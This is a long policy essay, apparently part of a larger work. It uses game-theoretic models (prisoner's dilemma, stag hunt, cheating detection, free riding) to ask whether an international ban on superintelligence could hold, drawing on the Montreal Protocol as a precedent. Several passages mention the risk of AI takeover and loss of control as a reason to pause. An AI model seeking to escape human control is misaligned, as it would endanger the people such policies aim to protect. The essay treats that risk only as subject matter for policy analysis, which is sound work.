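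The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had written that the logic of deterrence fails for AI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". A threshold of 50% is right only if disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. One reader objected that winning could be at least as good as disaster would be bad, because the winner would control the resources of the accessible universe. Algebra can't refute this objection, since how good winning is and how bad disaster is are value judgments. Calling the race a prisoner's dilemma requires the same judgments.

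Deadlock is also possible. Suppose the harm from losing is only 4, perhaps because the winner would share the benefits, and the chance of disaster is 1%. A mutual race is then worth about 2 to each side, more than restraint. A government that sees AI this way has no reason to want a ban, even one that everyone would keep.

### A pause that somebody eventually wins

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, using a more detailed model in which the two states can be unevenly matched and a state that pauses can still finish first. Most of them are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

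The model has four main variables. The capability gap measures how far the frontrunner leads the laggard. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where a safe loss is as good as a safe win, to 1, where the winner takes all. C measures how bad a disaster would be, compared with a safe win, which is worth 1. Technological uncertainty works much like luck. The more of it there is, the less a lead or a shortcut helps. It is supposed to represent doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, but in the equations somebody always wins.

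A state that pauses takes no risk of disaster, while a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. That figure is Roussel and colleagues' own judgment, based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

They then work out how costly a disaster has to be before a state would rather pause, and get four "strategic worlds":

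- **Preemption:** the only stable outcome is a race.
- **Trust:** both states would pause if they expected the other to, as in a stag hunt.
- **Safe Harmony:** the only stable outcome is a mutual pause.
- **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The boundaries come from two formulas. Let a be the winner's advantage, r the risk from racing, v the rival's chance of winning when both do the same thing, and b the risk from racing divided by the uncertainty. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

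C > a × v × (1 − e^(−b)) / r − 1

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival when

C > a × v × (1 − r) × (e^b − 1) / r − 1

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

In an even, winner-takes-all race with uncertainty of 0.2, if both states pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, so a pause is worth 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of finishing first to 68%, but 15% of those victories end in disaster. Racing is then worth 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C), where C is the harm from a disaster relative to the value of a safe win. This falls below 0.5 once C passes about 0.76, so a mutual pause is stable even if a disaster is only just over three-quarters as bad as a safe win is good.

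A state needs a higher C to justify pausing alone. If its rival is racing, pausing instead of joining the race lowers the state's chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 32%. It also lowers the chance of disaster from about 15% to about 10%, because the safer state sometimes finishes first. Pausing is therefore worthwhile only if C is above about 2.2.

With uncertainty of 0.1, the two thresholds rise to about 1.6 and 8.9, because shortcuts are more reliable and a state that races against a pausing rival has an 82% chance of finishing first. In the model, a mutual pause is therefore easier to sustain while nobody quite knows how to build superintelligence, which is a reason to negotiate early.

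Uneven races can go wrong in a different way. If the leader would win 73% of the time and uncertainty is 0.2, the leader should pause whatever the laggard does once the harm from a disaster reaches about 0.7. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 27% to 44% by racing, and it keeps racing until the harm reaches about 1.6. Between those two values, only the leader pauses. Pausing first to set a good example would not persuade the laggard to stop, because distrust isn't why it races.

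These low thresholds depend on the model's assumption that if both states pause, one of them still goes on to win safely. The pause delays superintelligence but leaves each state a chance of winning, which a permanent ban would remove. If each state valued a world without superintelligence at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the threshold in the even race would rise from 0.76 to about 2.7. The model is therefore better evidence for a temporary moratorium than for the decades-long halt in the MIRI draft.

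*The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven), a plain-language version of the paper, accepts that the major powers still seem to think racing is worth the risk. It argues only that a moratorium doesn't *have* to conflict with a state's interests, which is enough to refute the first premise as a general rule.

### Why the models disagree

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to substitute for people on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. In the model, one of them is certain to build AGI eventually.

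Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, since the second country can still use the technology. At equal speeds, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If one country accelerates alone, its chance rises to 70%. It gains 16, which is 20% of the 80-point difference between first and second. Accelerating also imposes a cost on both countries, from accidents, misuse or war. If that cost is below 16, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 16, the game has the structure of a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. In general, the dilemma arises when (0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c, where A and B are the values of coming first and second, c is the shared cost, and x is the chance that a country that doesn't accelerate beats one that does.

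Despite its title, the RAND report claims only that the race is a prisoner's dilemma if the prize for speed exceeds the danger of speed. A bigger difference from the other models is that its players can't choose to stop. They can only choose between careful and hasty development, so the result applies more directly to safety rules than to a ban.

RAND also assumes that the full shared cost arrives as soon as one country accelerates, so a country facing a reckless rival may as well be reckless too. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes much the same. In both models, a country always needs some confidence in the other side before it will hold back. Roussel and colleagues find that a state might pause alone because, in their model, a careful state sometimes wins and prevents the disaster. RAND's assumption is closer to the truth if an American company that stopped would simply be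 replaced by a reckless Chinese one.

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually believe that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both beliefs for the sake of argument and say that these beliefs imply that racing is very dangerous. A rival that expected to become defenseless might attack data centers before the project was complete. A technology able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, whoever ran the project could overpower the rest of the country, so a victory for the United States might end American democracy.

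They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for a stag hunt. In their example, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their text. With the payoffs in the text, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. This supports their claim that verification could be far from perfect and still work, though they chose the numbers only as an illustration.

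The most important assumption is that states want only security. A state that only wants to avoid domination gains hardly anything by winning if its rival has already stopped, so W in the earlier formula is close to zero, and so is the threshold. With W at 1 and disaster at −90, a 1.1% chance of disaster is enough to make restraint stable. But if a government wants global dominance or a huge economic lead for its own sake, W is large again. Trump's remark that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" sounds more like that kind of government.

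Even a purely defensive state might race if it distrusts its rival. Katzke and Futerman imagine that America sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If America considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will choose the 10% risk. They think inspections could remove this motive by greatly reducing the 20% figure.

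### Repeated games, and a game that ends

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, states can sustain cooperation if they play many times, because each can punish the other's cheating in later rounds, as in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues. The general result, called the folk theorem, is that cooperation can last if the players are patient enough and the game has no known end. If everyone knows which round is the last, they all cheat in it, because nobody can punish them afterward. Cooperating in the round before then earns no reward, so they cheat in that round too, and so on back to the first.

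*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that AI lacks the features that let repetition sustain cooperation. Overfishing visibly depletes the sea and makes further cheating less profitable, while an AI lead is mostly invisible and may grow. There may also be no later rounds, because the first to reach superintelligence could lock in its position and leave the loser unable to retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, similarly argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be unstable because "breakout", a sudden dash to superintelligence, would be too easy.

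RAND's repeated model makes the objection more precise. In the earlier example, accelerating alone is worth 16. If its shared harm is 10, the net temptation is 6. With a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each round, careful development has to be worth only about 0.7 more per round than acceleration to keep both countries careful. With a 50% chance, it has to be worth 6 more, so a ban would be hardest to keep when states believed superintelligence was close.

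The objection is strong against any agreement that relies on punishing a state after it has built superintelligence, but weaker if the other side can find out beforehand and restart its own program. In the example with a 5% chance of disaster, a state that cheats successfully gets 5. If its rival catches it in time, both race and it gets −4.5. If the probability of being caught in time is d, cheating is worth 5 × (1 − d) − 4.5 × d on average, which is positive unless d exceeds about 53%. So a ban can hold even in a prisoner's dilemma if inspectors have a slightly better than even chance of catching a cheat early enough. Whether they can depends on how easily they can tell forbidden work from permitted work.

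The 53% figure assumes that the rival detects cheating before the cheat gains a head start. Later detection is a weaker deterrent. Suppose the cheat has a 70% chance of winning the resumed race by the time its rival finds out. Getting caught then lowers its payoff by only 0.7, and the required chance of detection rises to 88%. If the head start gives it a 74% chance of winning, even certain detection won't deter it.

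In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies how this margin could change during a pause. Gan uses the same kind of calculation with different payoffs and finds that a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. But data centers keep growing during the pause, so a secret project started later would catch up faster. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it could no longer copy the leader's new discoveries. If the follower started two years into the pause, it would need less than six months. Inspections have to become more intensive to compensate, and after about 19 months they cost more than the agreement is worth to either side.

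Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the 19 months isn't a forecast. Halving that cost extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates, and it suggests that a ban on training should also limit the growth of computing power, because otherwise cheating becomes easier every year. Evenly matched rivals have even less time, since a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

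Deterrence also doesn't guarantee safety. At Gan's 32%, a state that did cheat would still succeed 68% of the time. The threat deters a rational government by making the gamble slightly unattractive, but it would offer little protection against a reckless one.

Very fast detection would further reduce the temptation to cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements enforced by devices built into AI chips. If one side broke such an agreement, the other could respond almost at once, so moving first would gain little unless a few hours were enough to win a decisive advantage. States might also threaten to sabotage a cheating state's project, though *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects such threats to slow AI without permanently stopping it.

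### When governments disagree about the danger

All these models assume that both sides see the same risk. Suppose instead that one government puts the chance of disaster at 2% and the other at 20%, with the payoffs from the first example. The confident government expects to gain 8 by racing against a rival that holds back, so it races. The worried government knows this, and its rational choice is to race too despite the risk it sees, because it expects −18 from racing and −26 from holding back. Persuading only the more cautious government therefore doesn't prevent the race.

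States can also keep a ban because they believe in the danger, or break it because they believe in the prize, even if neither is real. *Why AGI is not like climate change* makes this point about the prize, but it also concedes that the dilemma starts to turn into a stag hunt if racers are likely to lose control, and it recommends public demonstrations of such failures. During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated the probability, found it was tiny, and carried on. No one has a comparable calculation for superintelligence, so governments may keep disagreeing in good faith about the danger.

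Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders are growing more worried, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety summits of 2023 and 2024. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Xi has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have each put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more. These signs of concern don't show that anyone with the power to stop the race thinks its risks outweigh its benefits. In October 2026, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* reported that the president had refused to cooperate with China despite progress at a summit with Xi.

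The existence of an AI race doesn't show that racing is wise. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares AI developers to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can do the same. The horses might contain treasure or soldiers, and a city can't learn which by watching other cities pull hard. The two main rivals may not even want the same thing, since RAND cites evidence that China cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models.

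People can also race out of fear when the odds are poor. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had volunteers choose between safe and unsafe moves over at least five rounds. Appetite for risk alone didn't explain their unsafe choices. They also responded to their opponent's moves and to the fear of falling behind, and they tended to stick with their early choices. This suggests that a stag hunt can turn into a race even among people who aren't especially reckless. But the experiment is weak evidence about what a government would do, because the volunteers risked only a private setback, not a shared catastrophe.

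### More rivals, and the people who decide

Each additional rival makes it harder for a state to trust that all the others will hold back. Suppose a state needs to be at least 44% confident of this, and each rival will hold back with an independent probability of 90%. With one rival, the state can be 90% confident, but with eight, the chance that all of them hold back is 43%, just below the threshold. Roussel and colleagues expect a stable pause to be less likely with more players, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work showing that dividing an industry's resources among more developers shifts them toward speed. Games with many countries have other problems, including free riding, but the difficulty of trusting many rivals is already a reason to keep the number of capable builders small.

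A state's decisions also depend on the interests of individuals. A president who expects to leave office before a disaster could happen may care less about it. If the president gives it half its proper weight, the threshold in the first example rises from 10% to 18%. Some people might also want superintelligence for personal reasons. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that, for an individual, building it soon could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. The author doubted that many politicians think this way but was less sure about the heads of AI companies.

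Companies are likely to need the most outside pressure, because a company can't lose more than everything it has. Suppose a company gains 10 by winning and loses 10, the full value of its business, in a global disaster. The threshold is then a 50% chance of disaster. At a 20% chance, the states in the earlier example would keep a ban if they trusted each other, but the company would still gain 6 on average by racing against a rival that has stopped.

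Some companies may still have an interest in slowing down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment. Their AI becomes dangerous when its abilities get too far ahead of safety research, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint isn't. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria, and at high levels only restraint is. The firms hold back purely to protect their profits, with no government involved. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its newest systems can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when firms would stop only if their rivals did, and can't observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the other will give up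 first.

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Musk soon expressed support. You would expect this from companies in a stag hunt, though they give up little by endorsing a slowdown that hasn't started. Later that month, Trump gathered technology executives at the White House for an accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

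A treaty between states therefore needs domestic laws that change what companies stand to lose. The "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders and Casar bill would do that. In the example above, the company gains 6 if it gets away with racing and loses 10 if the government shuts it down, so a 38% chance of being caught would be enough to make it stop.

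## Participation, and how every country came to ban CFCs

A worldwide ban needs nearly 200 governments to join, and each can get most of the benefits without joining. If every other country stops making a gas that destroys ozone, a country that keeps making it has both the gas and a healthier ozone layer. Economists call this free riding. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models how far free riding limits treaties that no third party can enforce, and *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) does the same with much simpler mathematics.

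### Why a treaty tends to stay small

Suppose the world has 101 identical countries. Each country that abstains from the banned product loses 5 but brings a benefit of 2 to every country, itself included. A country that abstains alone is therefore 3 worse off. If all 101 abstain, each gains 202 and loses 5, which leaves it 197 better off.

Two countries that signed a treaty would each gain 4 and lose 5, so they wouldn't bother. Three would each gain 6 and lose 5, a net gain of 1. None of the three wants to leave, because the other two would then abandon the treaty and the gain would vanish. But a fourth country has no reason to join. It already gains 6 without joining, and as a member it would gain 8 and lose 5, a net gain of only 3. So the treaty stays at three members, and the world gets about 3% of what full cooperation would bring.

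In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here that ratio is 2.5, so the stable number is three. The members could threaten to disband unless every country joined, but nobody would believe them, because any three countries still gain by carrying on.

In this model, a treaty can include every country and hold together by itself only if it brings them little benefit. If each abstaining country brought a benefit of only 0.05, the ratio would be 100 and all 101 countries would join, but each would gain 0.05 instead of 197.

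Repeating the game lets patient players punish cheating in later rounds, but Barrett objects that governments talk to each other and can renegotiate. Suppose one of the 101 countries cheats for a year. To punish it, the other 100 go back to using the product the next year, while the cheat abstains to make amends. Each of the 100 would get 2 that year, compared with 197 if they forgave the cheat immediately. They would therefore forgive it, and the cheat knows that. Once Barrett rules out punishments that the punishers would rather cancel, the largest group that can sustain full cooperation is again three.

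This bears on the dispute between the Chayeses, who thought treaties rarely need punishments, and Downs and colleagues, who thought deep treaties do need them. Barrett assumes for the sake of argument that governments always keep the treaties they sign. Even then, the stable group in the example still has three members, because no norm obliges a government to sign.

The figure of three isn't a forecast for any real treaty, because Barrett's model assumes that all countries are identical. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, also point out that the consensus about small groups came from models with particular formulas for costs and benefits. Free-riding is a real problem, but its size depends on those formulas.

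### How a trade ban can tip the rest

A treaty can also penalize countries for staying out. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) studies treaties whose members restrict trade with nonmembers, who retaliate. Suppose each member loses trade worth 0.1 for every country outside the treaty, and each nonmember loses the same amount for every country inside. Apart from these losses, joining still leaves a country worse off by 3 on balance.

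| Other countries in the treaty | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 |
| 40 | 9 | 4 |
| 65 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 90 | 4 | 9 |
| 100 | 3 | 10 |

Every country gains by joining the treaty if more than 65 others are in it, loses if fewer are, and breaks even at exactly 65. This tipping point is half the number of other countries, plus the net cost of abstaining from CFCs divided by twice the trade loss, or 50 + 3/0.2 = 65.

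If the trade loss is only 0.02, the formula gives 125, but there are only 100 other countries. Even the last holdout would lose 3 by joining and only 2 by staying out. A tipping point exists only if the trade loss exceeds 0.03.

With a loss of 0.1, the trade ban turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Full participation and no participation are both equilibria, and the difficulty is getting from the second to the first. Since the tipping point is always above one half, the first countries to join take a risk. A treaty can remove most of that risk by taking effect only when enough countries have ratified it, so that countries lose nothing by signing before then.

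Barrett and Dannenberg tested this on students in Germany, who played for cash in groups of five with the same cost of 5 and benefit of 2. In the harder version, at least four of the five had to cooperate before the trade penalties made cooperation more profitable. When a single vote was enough to introduce the penalties, all 20 groups tried them, but fewer than half managed to coordinate. When four votes were needed and bound the people who cast them, only 15 groups tried, but all 15 succeeded. Groups that tried too early and failed rarely recovered. Students aren't governments, but this is decent evidence that a coalition should line up its members before it punishes outsiders.

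### The Montreal Protocol

CFCs were cheap, nontoxic and didn't burn, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids for electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs are stable enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

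The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above one of its stations had fallen by more than a third. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The first version only required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs over about a decade. Scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, but they did so within months.

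There were few producers to persuade. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and they brought in only about 2% of its revenue. It resisted regulation for over a decade, then endorsed international limits in 1986. By then environmentalists had sued the U.S. government to force domestic rules, and DuPont preferred rules that would also bind its foreign competitors. It still opposed a complete ban. In early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a NASA-led panel blamed CFCs for ozone loss, and within days DuPont promised to stop making them.

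Historians disagree about whether substitutes for CFCs made regulation possible or were developed because of it. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), emphasize DuPont's commercial interest. DuPont had identified promising replacements in the 1970s and was better placed than most rivals to develop them. Because the replacements would cost more than CFCs, DuPont could sell them in quantity only if governments took CFCs off the market. On this account, the treaty succeeded partly because the largest producer stood to profit from it.

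In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson argues that regulation drove the development of CFC substitutes. DuPont cut back its search for them around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, because customers wouldn't pay extra for substitutes unless they had to. In 1986 the company said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market. Parson finds no breakthrough before the 1987 treaty, but rapid progress after it. The economist Eugenie Dugoua later found that patents and scientific papers on CFC substitutes increased sharply after 1987, which supports Parson's account.

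The accounts can be reconciled, because the substitute chemicals existed before the treaty but affordable products for most uses came afterward. An AI ban couldn't count on the same help from industry. DuPont was giving up 2% of its sales and could hope to recover them by selling substitutes, while AI is the whole business of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Why countries joined

The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, in 1985 dollars. Most of the benefits came from preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. If the United States had made the cuts alone, it would have faced the same cost and gained $1,363 billion in benefits. Estimates over such a long period are very uncertain, but even if the agency had overestimated the benefits tenfold, the benefits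 of acting alone would have been more than six times the cost.

The United States, then, did not face a prisoner's dilemma, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in a 2007 article excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. In the previous section's terms, America was playing harmony. Barrett thinks every industrial country would have wanted to ban CFCs even if no other country did. This makes Montreal a less encouraging precedent than it first appears. But self-interest didn't make agreement automatic. Sunstein notes that Britain at first dismissed the ozone problem as greatly exaggerated.

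Poorer countries had less reason to join, and CFC factories could have moved to whichever of them stayed out. The treaty dealt with this partly by limiting members' consumption (production plus imports minus exports) as well as their production. It also banned members from trading with nonmembers in CFCs and in products containing them, such as refrigerators. According to *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, this stopped companies from moving to a nonmember and still selling to members. As more countries joined, the market open to nonmembers shrank. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes this as a tipping point that all but forced the remaining countries to join.

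Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that members never had to impose the trade ban, because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because imposing the ban would benefit members by keeping production from moving abroad. Negotiators had also planned to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards. They dropped the idea when experts judged it unworkable.

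The threat of trade restrictions is hard to separate from the other reasons countries had to join. South Korea, a large exporter of electronics and appliances, plausibly joined largely to protect its trade. Barrett and Dannenberg also cite a statistical study by the economist Ulrich Wagner, which found that early ratifications caused other countries to ratify because of the trade restriction.

In 1990 the treaty's members also agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries cover poorer countries' costs of complying. The initial budget was $160 million over three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined, and both did by 1992. By July 2007 rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion, far less than the treaty's estimated benefits to the United States alone.

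Developing countries also got more time. Industrial countries had to stop making and using CFCs by the end of 1995, apart from a few essential uses, while developing countries had until 2010. Every UN member state has now ratified the treaty.

### What happened to the ozone layer

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the treaty's success, because it depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. About 37 million tons of ozone were missing when the hole was at its worst, compared with an average of 50 million between 1990 and 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years by average area, according to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026). An unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica, prolonged the losses. The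 scientists said that the hole would have been even larger without the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals.

The amount of those chemicals in the air is better evidence. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that since about 2000, their level above Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to where it was before the ozone hole appeared. The 2022 international assessment projected that if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

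In 2009 a team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman simulated a world that had never regulated CFCs and produced more of them every year. By 2065 the simulated world had lost about two-thirds of its ozone. That figure probably overstates what the treaty achieved, because if Barrett is right, industrial countries would have made large cuts anyway. But if production had moved elsewhere as they cut, the outcome could still have been much worse than it was.

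Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), one family of substitutes for CFCs, don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members adopted an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase them down as well. WMO counts 164 parties to the amendment and expects it to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century.

### Smuggling, and the return of CFC-11

The staggered deadlines created an opportunity for smugglers. By 1996 Americans could no longer legally buy newly made CFCs, but millions still drove cars whose air conditioners needed them. Factories in China and India could still make CFCs legally, and Russia kept producing them after its own deadline. Smugglers often labeled new CFCs as recycled ones, which were still legal to sell. Customs officers in Miami reportedly ranked CFCs second only to cocaine among contraband by value.

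Estimates from the mid-1990s put the illegal trade in CFCs at 16,000 to 38,000 tonnes a year worldwide, only about 2% to 4% of the roughly one million tonnes the world used each year before the treaty. The illegal trade shrank as old equipment wore out and the remaining legal factories closed. Rich countries helped pay for Russia to shut its plants by the end of 2000.

A more serious breach came after the worldwide deadline and involved CFC-11, once widely used to make insulating foam. By 2010 production was supposed to be close to zero, though old foam and refrigerators were still leaking it. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that its concentration in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern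 Hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a new source in the north, and measurements in Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam manufacturers and found 18 companies in ten provinces that admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues combined readings from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind. They found that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year than before 2013, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

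China inspected foam factories, shut down illegal producers and prosecuted some of the people involved. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to around 52,000, roughly their level before the breach. No other country had to restrict trade with China. Montzka and colleagues concluded that the world had probably avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

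The trade ban did not prevent this, because it punishes countries for staying out, and China was a member. Scientists caught the cheating because CFC-11 mixes into the air and lasts for about 50 years, so a few stations can detect a secret factory thousands of kilometers away. But about six years passed between the start of the rise and the first published report. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay, but an AI ban might have only months to catch a cheat. Detection is not guaranteed even for CFCs. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing.

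### Why the Kyoto Protocol did worse

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 asked industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by an average of about 5% by 2008–2012. It set no limits for developing countries. The United States never ratified it. William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer's estimates of a $325 billion cost to the United States and a $12 billion benefit suggest why, since joining wasn't worthwhile for the country even if everyone complied. The United States stood to gain from the Montreal Protocol even if no other country complied.

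Kyoto also had nothing like the trade ban. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. But Barrett points out that each country would negotiate its own next limit, so it could ask for a generous one and escape the penalty. Canada ratified Kyoto, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30 percentage points above its target.

Adding a trade ban would have been difficult because making almost anything releases carbon dioxide. Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but they can't tell from a steel beam how much coal went into making it. A ban on all trade with nonmembers would be simpler, but more severe punishments tend to be less believable, and the nonmembers might retaliate.

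CFCs are also greenhouse gases. Barrett cites an estimate that by 2007 the Montreal Protocol had cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol was designed to.

### Chips as a reward for joining

Some governments have no superintelligence project to give up, but they still matter to an AI ban, mainly because companies could move to their countries if the major powers signed, just as CFC factories could have moved. A coalition would need to offer these governments something they'd lose by staying out, most obviously access to advanced chips, cloud services and the leading AI models.

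A few countries control most of that access. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing chips. The American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud services outside China.

Denying holdouts access to chips, cloud services and models would work differently from the trade ban in Barrett and Dannenberg's model, where a holdout's losses grow with every new member. Suppose a state would lose 3 on balance by joining an AI ban and 8 by losing that access. Once the suppliers have joined and agreed to serve only members, a state that imports everything should join whether the treaty has five members or 95. But a state that can replace three-quarters of what it would lose with its own products loses only 2 by staying out, so it stays out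 however many others have joined.

China is the clearest example of such a state. Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them, although these chips lag behind the best that TSMC makes. American export controls have restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, so threatening to withhold them would add little pressure. Offering to restore access might have more effect. China could also undermine a coalition it hadn't joined by selling its own chips to other holdouts, and its companies already publish open-weight models that anyone can download.

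The United States would be at least as hard to bring in. In theory, Taiwan could withhold its chips and the Netherlands its chipmaking machines, but both rely on the United States for defense. Chip access could therefore help draw other countries into a coalition that the United States and China had already joined, as in the MIRI draft, but it probably couldn't bring in either of those two. Both would need to want the ban for other reasons, such as fear of losing control of superintelligence.

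The threat would also be less believable than Montreal's. Chip companies would lose their sales to every country that stayed out, whereas CFC producers could sell substitutes to the countries that joined. Nvidia has lobbied for years against limits on its exports, and in December 2025 Trump said the company could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received 25% of the revenue. Making exceptions for money will make it harder for the U.S. to convince holdouts that it would cut them off.

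Rewarding countries with chips for joining an AI ban is risky, because the chips that run permitted AI can also train forbidden AI. Countries that joined the Montreal Protocol got help to stop using CFCs, but chips would make an AI ban easier to break. The coalition could reduce this risk by renting out computing power from data centers in supplier countries instead of shipping the chips. It could then cut off a member that broke the ban, which it can't do once the chips are in that member's own buildings.

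## Military usefulness, and why blinding lasers were banned

Giving up CFCs was fairly cheap, because manufacturers soon had other ways to cool a refrigerator. Skeptics of arms control think states likewise ban only the weapons they can do without. If the skeptics are right, the bans that held are poor precedents for AI, which many governments expect to be decisive in war and business.

The claim can easily become circular, because anyone can say afterward that a weapon must have been useless if the ban on it held, and useful if the ban collapsed. Testing the claim means judging usefulness from other evidence, such as what armies spent on the weapon, what their planners wrote about it and how it performed in earlier wars. It also means comparing the weapon with the best permitted alternative. Suppose a million dollars' worth of a new weapon would disable 100 enemy soldiers, and a million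 dollars' worth of rifles would disable 95. The new weapon works well, but an army that buys rifles instead loses only 5% of the effect. If the rifles would disable only 20, the army loses 80%.

A full counterexample would be a state that gives up a weapon its own generals rate highly and can't replace, and then goes without it in a war it might lose. A state that gives up such a weapon in peacetime is a weaker counterexample, because it hasn't yet had to fight without the weapon.

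### From science fiction to a treaty

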